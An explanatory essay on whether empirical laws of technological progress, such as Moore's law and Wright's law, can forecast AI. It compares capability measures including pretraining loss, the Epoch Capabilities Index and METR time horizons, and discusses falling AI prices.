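# Whether Empirical Laws of Hardware and Industrial Progress Can Forecast AI

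## What are Moore's law and Wright's law, and how well do they forecast?

Moore's law began as the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubled at a steady pace, at first every year and later about every two years (*Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*). Researchers now use the name more loosely, for any technology whose cost or performance improves by a constant percentage per year. Wright's law, or the experience curve, relates improvement to production rather than time. The American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported in 1936 that each doubling of aircraft production cut the labour time for a further aircraft by 20 percent. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) gives the usual range for other industries as 5 to 30 percent.

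Engineers and energy planners have long used both laws to forecast costs. Since the late 2010s, forecasters have applied the same method to artificial intelligence, extrapolating past growth in computing power, efficiency and test scores. The method has a good record with manufactured goods, but people disagree about whether AI is similar enough to them for that record to apply.

### The two formulas

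Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write the general version of Moore's law as an exponential. With p for the cost of one unit, t for time in years and m for the yearly rate of decline, it is

p(t) = p(0) · e^(−mt)

A value of 0.105 for m means that cost falls by 10 percent every year. Time is the only variable, so the formula leaves out spending, research and sales, even though chip makers spent heavily to keep up their pace.

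Wright's law replaces time with cumulative production, x, which counts every unit made since the first:

p = A · x^(−w)

Here A is the cost of the first unit and w is a constant, the experience exponent. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), whatever x was before. An exponent of 0.32 therefore means that the cost falls by 20 percent between the 100th and 200th aircraft, and again by 20 percent between the 10,000th and 20,000th. The usual explanation is learning by doing, meaning that workers and firms find better methods as they make the product.

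The two formulas look like rival theories of progress. In 1979 Devendra Sahal, a scholar of technology, pointed out that under one common condition they are the same theory. Suppose cumulative production itself grows exponentially at a rate g:

x(t) = x(0) · e^(gt)

Solving for time gives t = ln(x/x(0)) / g. Put that into Moore's law and the calendar drops out:

p = p(0) · (x/x(0))^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law, with the exponent w = m/g. Conversely, if Wright's law holds and production grows exponentially at rate g, cost falls exponentially with time at the rate m = w·g.

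If a product's cumulative production grows 40 percent a year while its cost falls 10 percent a year, the growth rate g is ln(1.4), or 0.336, and the rate of decline m is −ln(0.9), or 0.105. Dividing m by g gives an exponent of about 0.31, and 2^(−0.31) is about 0.80, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by about 20 percent. As a check, cumulative production doubles in slightly over two years at this rate, and two years of 10 percent declines cut the cost by 19 percent.

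Real products come close to this. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated the three quantities separately for 51 products and technologies. Five of them show how well the identity holds, and where it loosens (the yearly rates are logarithmic, like m and g above):

| Technology | Decline in cost, m | Growth of cumulative production, g | m divided by g | Exponent w, estimated directly |
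|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| DRAM memory chips | 0.446 | 0.634 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Solar modules | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Laser diodes | 0.293 | 0.824 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

For laser diodes and wind turbines, production grew in fits and starts, and the match is worse.

The two laws give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. If growth in cumulative production in the worked example slowed from 40 percent a year to 10 percent, cost would still fall 10 percent a year under Moore's law, but about 3 percent a year under Wright's law. Solar power may soon provide a real example. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that at present growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth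 has to slow before then. Their median forecast for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 is about 8 dollars per megawatt-hour under Moore's law, and 12 to 15 dollars under Wright's law with plausible assumptions about how much solar the world will build.

The choice of law also matters for policy. If making more of something causes its cost to fall, a government can lower the cost by ordering more, whereas under Moore's law it can only wait. Peacetime data rarely show whether production causes the fall, because production and time rise together. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) studied American military production in the Second World War, when the war rather than falling prices drove most of the demand. It found that production experience and progress independent of it contributed to falling costs in roughly similar proportions.

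### Tests on past technologies

The standard way to test a forecasting rule is hindcasting. The researcher picks a past year, fits the formula only to earlier data, forecasts the later years, and compares the forecast with what happened. This is a harder test than fitting a curve to the whole record, because a formula with enough adjustable terms can fit any set of past data.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) was the first large comparison of this kind. The researchers tested six formulas on cost and production data for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy technologies and beer, in series of 10 to 39 years. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula based only on yearly output, which represents economies of scale, did worse over short periods. A formula that combined Wright's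 law and Moore's law fitted past data well but produced large, erratic errors on new data, so the researchers dropped it from the ranking.

They measured error by taking the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and actual cost, ignoring its sign, and then taking the square root. This error grew linearly with the length of the forecast, by about 0.025 for each further year. Using solar data ending in 2009, for example, they forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The forecast is therefore informative at ten years but rather loose at twenty. Errors also varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

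Lafond and colleagues compared the two laws again using a different statistical method. For each of their 51 technologies, they used six years of data at a time to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. In the vast majority of cases, the two laws' forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, even though the researchers gave it the actual figures for future production, which a real forecaster would not have.

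Part of the explanation is that cumulative production is a running total, so it is much smoother than the yearly figures that go into it and hard to distinguish from a steady trend over time. By the paper's formula, when output grows about 10 percent a year, the variance in the growth of cumulative production is only about a twentieth of the variance in the growth of yearly output.

Some studies have not found the two laws nearly tied. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 test in which the experience curve did far better than a time trend, and a 2016 study in which costs kept falling exponentially in fields where experience, measured by patents, had not grown exponentially. After tests on about 60 technologies, Baumgärtner and Farmer regard the two laws as the best statistical methods yet found for forecasting average global costs, but consider it an open question which is better.

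These tests favor the laws because they use technologies already known to have improved. Farmer and Lafond, who made 6,391 forecasts with Moore's law alone, started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant fall in cost. They left out 13, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and maize. That is reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster starting out does not know which technologies will improve. Commercial nuclear power and practical solar cells appeared within about two years of each other in the 1950s. Nuclear electricity then became two or three times more expensive in the United States, while the price of solar modules fell by a factor of more than 2,000. The tests are good evidence that a decline in cost tends to continue once it is well under way, but much weaker evidence that a given new technology will have such a decline.

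### What the successful forecasts had in common

All of these forecasts were about things that could be measured in the same unit throughout. Nagy and colleagues included a data series only if the product kept the same "functional unit", such as a tonne of a chemical or a watt of solar capacity. They acknowledge that this rule is approximate, since a transistor in a modern chip performs differently from earlier ones. Farmer and Lafond describe finding invariant units as a problem throughout the field. A kilowatt-hour of electricity works well as a unit, but a television set works badly because televisions kept improving while statisticians still counted each set as one unit.

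McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010) conclude in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* that an extrapolation of costs may hold only while the product faces fixed performance criteria. They give the example of the Model T Ford, whose cost followed Wright's law quite well for as long as Ford made it. Ford then brought out better cars, which cost more. Similarly, the cost of building coal-fired power stations fell by a factor of more than five between 1902 and 1970, then rose, at least in part because regulators began to require pollution controls.

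The length of a data series also matters. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of data without gaps, so a series that starts with the language models of 2019 would still be too short for their dataset. Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors shrank as they used more past years, up to 16, the most they could test properly. But a short series should not count too heavily against AI, since most of the hindcasts used only six years of data at a time and still did fairly well.

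The last feature the tests share is that researchers forecast the same quantity they had measured. For example, they used past costs of solar modules to predict future costs of solar modules. They did not use those costs to predict how many households would give up their gas boilers.

### How a language model is made

Most forecasts of AI progress concern large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Such a model is a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. These start out random, and developers then set them in two main stages.

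The first is pretraining, in which developers feed the model an enormous quantity of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. Over trillions of tokens the model picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help it predict text.

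Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts the next token. It is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a loss of 1.39, and at a probability of 1/2 the loss would be 0.69. The loss falls as the model trains on more text, along a curve similar in shape to Wright's. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) describes an engineer who plans the next large model as using Wright's curve, with tokens in place of aircraft. The resemblance is only mathematical, since the tokens are practice material for one model and not goods that an industry has produced.

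In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or writing software, and a checking program, a person or another model scores the attempts. The training program then makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of steps that led to high scores. Much of a current model's skill at long, practical tasks comes from this stage. Pretraining loss does not measure this skill, because the aim is no longer to predict text.

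Both stages require training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common approximation for pretraining is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × 10^24 operations. The compute a developer can afford depends on its budget and on price-performance, the computing power that a dollar of hardware buys.

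Developers also make algorithmic progress, which means getting the same result from fewer operations through better model designs, data or training methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability. Its simple example is the compute needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. If next year's methods reach that loss with half the operations, efficiency has doubled.

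### Inputs, efficiency and capabilities

A forecast about AI can therefore concern inputs, efficiency or capabilities. Forecasts of inputs cover chips, electricity, money and computation, such as the number of operations the largest training run of 2030 will use. Forecasts of efficiency cover questions such as how much compute it will take in 2030 to match a 2026 model. Most people outside the field want to know about capabilities, such as whether a system in 2030 will be able to run a laboratory or do an accountant's job.

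The successes of Moore's law and Wright's law are better evidence for forecasts of AI compute than for forecasts of AI capability. An arithmetic operation is as stable a unit as a kilowatt-hour, and a forecast of compute from past compute has the same form as a forecast of solar prices from past solar prices. Efficiency can be measured in a similarly consistent way if researchers hold the target fixed, as they do with GPT-2's loss. Capability has no natural unit, so forecasters use test scores or the length of the tasks that a model can finish. To forecast capability from inputs, they must also assume what a given amount of compute and efficiency will enable a model to do. None of the hindcasts on chemicals, chips and solar panels required an assumption of that kind.

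Those who favour trend-based forecasts cite hindcasts, which test a forecasting method on past data. Dozens of technologies with separate histories followed the same simple curves, and forecasters could predict their costs without understanding the particular causes. Baumgärtner and Farmer remark that a few people foresaw cheap solar power by extending the trend, but few others listened to them. On this view, AI is another technology with a steady trend, and the burden of proof lies with anyone who expects that trend to change. Critics answer that the curves worked for products that changed little and had years of cost data. AI systems change in kind from year to year, their growth depends on budgets that companies can cut, and a forecast of cheaper or larger computation may not show what the systems will be able to do.

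## What should a law of AI progress measure?

AI capability has no single measure like the dollars per watt that solar forecasters use. Customers want AI for different tasks, such as writing software, checking contracts or proving theorems, and a model can get better at one without getting better at the others. Forecasters must therefore choose a proxy for capability, and the trend they find depends a good deal on which one they choose.

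The simplest proxy for AI progress is the score on a fixed test, or benchmark, but benchmarks become less informative as scores approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020 on academic and professional subjects. GPT-2 scored 32.4 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. GPT-3 reached 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent in 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93 percent without cheating. A trend line through these scores would wrongly suggest that AI progress almost stopped after 2023, because the exam had become too easy to distinguish good models from better ones.

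Test designers can write a harder exam, but a score of 40 percent on the new one can't be compared with 90 percent on the old one. Forecasters have mostly turned to pretraining loss, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon instead.

### Pretraining loss

The loss is the average of −ln(q) over the tokens of a test text, where q is the probability the model gave the correct token. A loss of L means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^(−L), so a fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.91 means that probability rose from about 37 to 40 percent. Researchers also report perplexity, which is e^L, so they sometimes call the loss log-perplexity.

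In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues for loss as a shared measure. Pachocki regards pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence and most other techniques as ways of harnessing it. To support the proposal, OpenAI published a series of its own models' losses in November 2026. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the series covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on one fixed sample of OpenAI's own program code. The sample had to be text that no model had seen in training, because models can memorise their training text. Internal code works well for this because it has never been public, according to a member of the GPT-4.5 team quoted in *GPT 4.5*.

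Loss suits trend-fitting because it has no maximum score and moves in small steps, and because OpenAI kept the test text the same throughout. But loss is averaged per token, so it depends on how a developer cuts text into tokens. Suppose one model splits a passage into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, for a total of 900. A second model predicts the whole passage equally well but splits it into 900 longer tokens, so its average loss is 1.00 and it looks worse. Dividing the total by something fixed, such as the number of characters, removes the problem.

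*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI admits that the test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

Comparisons between companies are harder still, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published the loss curve of Anthropic's Claude models. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights.

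### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who adapted item response theory, a branch of statistics that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score, as a fraction of full marks, is

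score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50 percent. The slope determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. The formula predicts that a model with a capability of 140 will score 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI, and that a model at 150 will score 59 and 72 percent. Going from 20 to 80 percent takes about 35 points of extra capability on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

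C, D and α are all unknown beforehand, so a program searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Models that took more than one test link those tests together. If a 2023 model and a 2024 model took the same easy exam, and the 2024 model and a 2026 model took the same hard one, the program can place all three on one scale, even though the oldest and newest share no exam. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so if the index rises steadily over time, that is a finding from the scores rather than an assumption of the formula.

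The formula does not determine the zero point or the size of a unit. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving every slope. Epoch AI sets the zero point and unit by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, from which Epoch AI currently calculates scores for 264 models. Faults in those benchmarks affect the index. Epoch AI's first version of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43 percent in the main tiers, and Epoch AI rescaled the scores to allow for it. Scores for old models can also shift a little when new results come in, because the program fits all the results at once, whereas a new solar panel doesn't change the recorded output of older ones.

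### The time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures them on a scale of human working time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes and re-examines the procedure. METR assembled 228 tasks related to software engineering, each with instructions and an automatic scoring program. It typically timed about four engineers on each task and took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For 29 percent of the tasks, it could not get valid timings, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI system then attempted the tasks several times, and METR counted only whether it succeeded, not how long it took.

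METR's original method fits a separate curve to each system's results. If p is the system's chance of success and t is the human time for the task, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log2(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Every doubling of the task length lowers it by b. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which p is one half, where the left side is zero and t = 2^(a/b). For example, if t is in minutes, a system with a = 4 and b = 0.8 has a horizon of 2^5, or 32 minutes. It has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at an 8-minute task and a 31 percent chance at a 64-minute one. For an 80 percent success rate, the horizon is slightly under 10 minutes.

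A time horizon is far easier to grasp than a point on the ECI. Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's horizon at about 4 minutes, and it is easy to picture a 4-minute task. But a horizon measures success on METR's tasks, which are scored automatically, and an hour of software work may be much easier or harder for an AI system than an hour of a nurse's or a lawyer's work.

### Where the measures disagree

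OpenAI's losses fell slowly from 2022 through 2025, by about 0.022 a year on Cotra and Denain's fitted line, then much faster in 2026. The series starts at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Mowshowitz sees little difference on the chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years later. But on the public ECI, Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 126 and GPT-5.2 a score of 153, a gap about twice as large as the one between GPT-4 and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

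Kaplan used the same series to argue against relying on loss. The table lists the losses Faisal reports for four OpenAI models alongside two sets of index scores. The first set comes from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which adds many private benchmarks. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, the internal scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, though the two are close for these models.

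| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's internal index | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 138 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but is clearly behind o3 on either index. Epoch AI's 90 percent range is 135 to 139 for GPT-4.5 and 145 to 149 for o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the internal index.

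Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the disagreement. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to work through a problem at length before answering, and a measurement taken on the pretrained model doesn't capture the effect of that training. Pachocki acknowledges in his post that such reasoning does not reduce perplexity. Among OpenAI's models without this extra training, loss and the index at least give the same order. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 had successively lower losses and scored 126, 129 and 138 on the index. Kaplan therefore treats loss as setting a rough lower bound on a model's capabilities, but no upper bound. He still finds it useful in research, for instance to forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining.

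Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much of the improvement in models is not reflected in their loss. He took 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each, correcting for differences in tokens. He then fitted a formula to predict a model's ECI from that loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of that pace came from something other than lower loss.

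The result held whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or a mixture of other text, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's choice of code distorts its chart. He is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading companies' private models. OpenAI's figures up to 2025 suggest that the share missed by loss was larger for those models.

A law of falling loss could therefore have held perfectly from 2023 to 2025 without capturing most of what users noticed. Loss is also easy to raise without making a model less capable. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be arbitrarily capable.

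### What a doubling of the time horizon means

To fit its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight-line term, log2(t), with a flexible curve that could never decrease and was the same for all systems. A more elaborate version also gave each task its own difficulty and accounted for similarities between tasks in the same family. They repeatedly fitted the models to four-fifths of the data and scored their predictions on the rest. The elaborate version predicted success better overall than the standard method.

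The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. In that range, tasks that take people much longer are hardly any harder for AI systems. Improving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4, at 4 minutes, is in the flat range, so a fairly small gain in ability could take a successor to 30 minutes, which is nearly three doublings.

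Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. Their models do not use release dates, so the growth comes from the data rather than from an assumption about time. But unlike a transistor count, which is measured directly, a time horizon is a statistical estimate that a better model of the same data can change. If some early doublings took relatively little improvement in underlying ability, the historical doubling time could mislead forecasters by making that ability seem to have grown faster than it did. The best models now have time horizons well beyond 30 minutes, where the straight-line assumption fits better. Still, the finding shows that a doubling need not always represent the same gain in ability, and METR will need new, longer tasks to measure later models.

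### Joining one measurement to the next

New tasks create another problem, because a long trend then has to span several versions of a test. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of the public evidence for such a forecast. It covers 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions, with evidence up to 12 August 2026.

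Costa compared the horizons of seven systems that METR had measured with both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of its task collection. On a logarithmic scale, the line relating new horizons to old ones had a slope of about 1.21, with a 95 percent interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplied every horizon by the same factor, which would not change doubling times. With a slope of 1.21, one doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, so a doubling time of six months would become five months without any change in the AI systems.

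For ordinary exams, the answer can depend on a seemingly harmless choice of how to express the scores. Costa related the scores of six systems on MMLU to their scores on MMLU-Pro, a revised exam with different questions and answer options. The slope was 0.98 using the logarithm of the odds, which suggests a simple shift, but 1.31 using raw percentages and 1.98 using logarithms of the percentages. The data do not show which is right. Costa calculates that comparisons this small can reliably detect only distortions of about 25 percent or more, and that detecting one of 10 percent would take roughly 23 to 31 systems measured on both exams.

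Relating capability to computing power requires measures of both, but only seven of the 62 audited systems had both a published estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. All 35 downloadable models had a compute estimate but none had a horizon, while 19 of the 27 private models, including every one from 2026, lacked a compute estimate. METR's programme also produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results. If its choice of tasks favours some kinds of ability, that bias affects most of the record, and having many results from the same source does not reduce it.

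These shares describe a sample that Costa selected for a particular analysis. A broader collection, such as the ECI's 59 benchmarks, would depend less on METR. The lack of compute figures for private models is harder to overcome, because the companies that hold them have largely stopped publishing them. Costa concludes that a dated forecast is also a claim about a particular version of a test and how its results connect to earlier results, and that a forecaster ought to include that uncertainty in the range.

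### Do the measures share a common factor?

Supporters of trend forecasting can accept most of these criticisms and still have a good reply, which is that a measure does not have to be a physical quantity. If scores on many different tests rise together, the tests must be measuring something in common. Ho and colleagues found that scores largely did rise together. Using one number per model, their formula accounted for an average of 71 percent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81 percent on those with more than 40. The formula was fitted to these same scores, so the figures somewhat overstate how well it would predict new ones.

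Comparison with METR's results is a harder test because time horizons come from a different method. Ho and colleagues picked about 60 percent of the models at random, fitted a line from estimated capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, and checked it on the remaining models. Capability accounted for 85 percent of the variation (R² = 0.85), while single benchmarks with enough data had a median R² of 0.62. Combining benchmarks evidently removes some of their individual quirks.

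Researchers have also measured Moore's law in different units. They first counted components on a chip, then tracked the cost of transistors and memory, and AI forecasters now use the computing power that a dollar buys. Changing units did not make the law useless, and on this view AI forecasters can also switch benchmarks as long as the broad trend carries over.

The reply is a good answer to the claim that capability scores are arbitrary, but it is less convincing as a defence of extrapolation. Any two quantities that both climbed between 2023 and 2025 will correlate strongly over those years, because old models do badly on both and new models do well on both. A forecaster needs to know whether they would still move together if developers changed their methods. Loss and the index were closely correlated for OpenAI's models until reinforcement learning broke the relationship, so an observer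 in early 2024 could have found the correlation and wrongly expected it to last.

Ho and colleagues also found that companies specialise. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, and worse on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The researchers say that a single number cannot capture everything a model can do, and that they chose one for simplicity. METR's time horizons are now one of the index's 59 benchmarks, so a future check of the index against them would be slightly circular, though one benchmark in 59 can hardly produce a close match by itself.

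The comparison with Moore's law is also imperfect, because measures of AI capability are harder to convert into one another than measures of chip progress. An engineer can count the transistors on a chip, look up its price and time its calculations, and so work out how one version of the law relates to another. For AI capability, the conversion has to be estimated, sometimes from as few as the six or seven systems in Costa's comparisons.

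### Do equal steps on an index mean equal gains?

Forecasters often draw the ECI as a straight line, which suggests that AI improves by the same amount every year. Epoch AI's *FAQ* partly supports this reading. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but Epoch AI adds that other things people care about may not be linear in the index. Under the ECI's formula, equal steps are equal only in the sense that they multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. A ten-point rise anywhere on the scale multiplies those odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI.

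Nor do the scores themselves require a straight line. Define a new measure of capability as K = 2^(C/5), and a new measure of difficulty in the same way as H = 2^(D/5). The formula then becomes

score = K^s / (K^s + H^s), where s = 5α / ln 2

This predicts the same score for every model on every benchmark, yet K doubles whenever C rises by five points. Epoch AI estimates that the index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. In terms of K, this is sevenfold growth every year. A forecaster could therefore chart the same progress as linear or exponential, and no benchmark result could show that either chart was wrong.

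Five points was chosen because a gain of that size roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon when Epoch AI launched the index. Suppose a model at 130 could do 20-minute tasks. By that conversion, a model at 140 could do 80-minute tasks and a model at 150 could do tasks of more than five hours. Both ten-point gains multiply the horizon by four, but the first adds one hour and the second adds four. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch complicates the conversion further, because a doubling there takes less extra ability than a doubling at horizons of several hours.

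How much a step is worth depends on the work. The improvement from 80 minutes to five hours may bring only better reliability to someone whose jobs all take half an hour, and neither step may be enough for someone who needs a week of unsupervised work. A straight line on the index is a reasonable basis for forecasting its future values and scores on tests like those it contains. But a laboratory or an accounting firm can't use it to tell whether the next ten points will be worth more to it than the last ten.

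## Does AI get cheaper through learning by doing?

Learning by doing is the usual explanation of Wright's law for manufactured goods. If AI also gets cheaper as more of it is produced, its price will fall more slowly once growth in usage slows, but if the savings come from research, usage may have little effect on the price.

### What does an AI company produce?

The aircraft workers in Wright's data built similar machines many times, but AI developers can copy a trained model for almost nothing and don't need to get better at it. Most of their skill goes into the next model, which is a new design and may differ in size, structure and training data.

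The unit of production is also unclear. Counting models or training runs would give a small research model the same weight as GPT-5. The largest training runs have also become more expensive since 2020, so a curve of cost per run would slope upwards.

The token is a better candidate. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) treats it as the product that AI companies sell. Training is then a fixed cost, between $1 million and $400 million in Du's account, and each token adds a small cost for chips, memory and electricity. Companies produce tokens continuously and in enormous numbers, much as a factory produces bolts.

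But a token is not the stable functional unit that Nagy and colleagues required. In Du's data, a million tokens cost $0.15 with GPT-4o mini and $10 with o3, and the two models may need very different numbers of tokens to answer the same question. Researchers can avoid this problem by tracking the price of a fixed result, such as a score of 75 percent on an exam. But there is no matching count of production, because the total number of tokens served includes answers of every quality. An experience curve for AI therefore has to relate the price of a fixed result to a production count that measures something else.

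### How experience could lower the cost

Engineers who run a large AI service can learn to run it more cheaply. Chips spend much of their time fetching a model's parameters from memory, so processing many users' requests as a batch costs less than processing them one at a time. Engineers can use real traffic to work out how large the batches should be and how to keep the chips busy when demand varies. They can also test techniques such as speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for a large one to check together.

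Some of the saving comes from size rather than experience. A company with more customers can process requests in larger batches, but it would lose that advantage if half its customers left. It would still keep the better methods it had learned by doing.

Developers can also use users' ratings, corrections and abandoned tasks to find out where a model fails and to produce new training material. This may let a small model do what only a large one could do before, which appears in the data as a lower price for the same performance.

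Developers may also learn from large training runs. Some faults in a training method appear only at that scale, so a team that has completed several large runs may waste less compute on the next. This experience comes from training models, so the number of tokens served to customers would be a poor measure of it.

### Prices of models already on sale

In an aircraft factory, learning lowers the cost of a design already in production. If AI worked the same way, a model should get cheaper while it stays on sale. Zhu (2026) tested this in *The Price of Intelligence* with 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models, most of them from archived web pages. From January 2025 to July 2026, the prices of existing models fell by only about 7 percent a year. If a model's cumulative tokens grew tenfold in a year, its price would have fallen by about 2 percent per doubling, compared with 20 percent for Wright's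 aircraft.

Zhu then used a scale built from benchmark scores to hold capability fixed, and estimated that the price of a token fell by about 40 percent a year (95 percent interval 10 to 59 percent). The average price of the models on sale rose slightly, so buyers gained by getting better models for similar money. Half of the total decline at fixed capability came in February and September 2025, when companies launched models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini. Zhu found no further decline from January to July 2026.

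This looks more like a series of new designs than steady improvement on a production line. But Zhu could only observe list prices, which may stay the same when a company's costs fall. The company may keep the savings as profit or pass them on to large customers through private discounts.

### The price of a given capability

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports a much faster decline. It summarises an Epoch AI study that tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The yearly fall was 7- to 10-fold for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

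Their main example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series scored 75 percent at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost fell 725-fold, or more than 80-fold a year, which is much faster than the average decline.

The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price falls 66 percent a quarter at first (75-fold a year) and 32 percent a quarter two years later (4.7-fold a year). They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. The decline can also be uneven. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), the cost of reaching a given score on FrontierMath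 changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

Epoch AI compared the average decline with four older technologies. Its multiples are ratios of logarithmic rates. For example, TechSpot reports that lithium batteries became about 100 times cheaper between 1991 and 2024, which is a fall of about 13 percent a year. The logarithmic rate for AI, ln(13), is about 18 times as large. The same conversion gives a yearly figure for each of the others:

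| Technology | How many times faster AI's price has fallen | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed benchmark score | – | 92% |
| DNA sequencing | 4 | 47% |
| Computing power | 6 | 35% |
| Lithium batteries | 18 | 13% |
| Electricity, in the century to 1973 | 54 | 5% |

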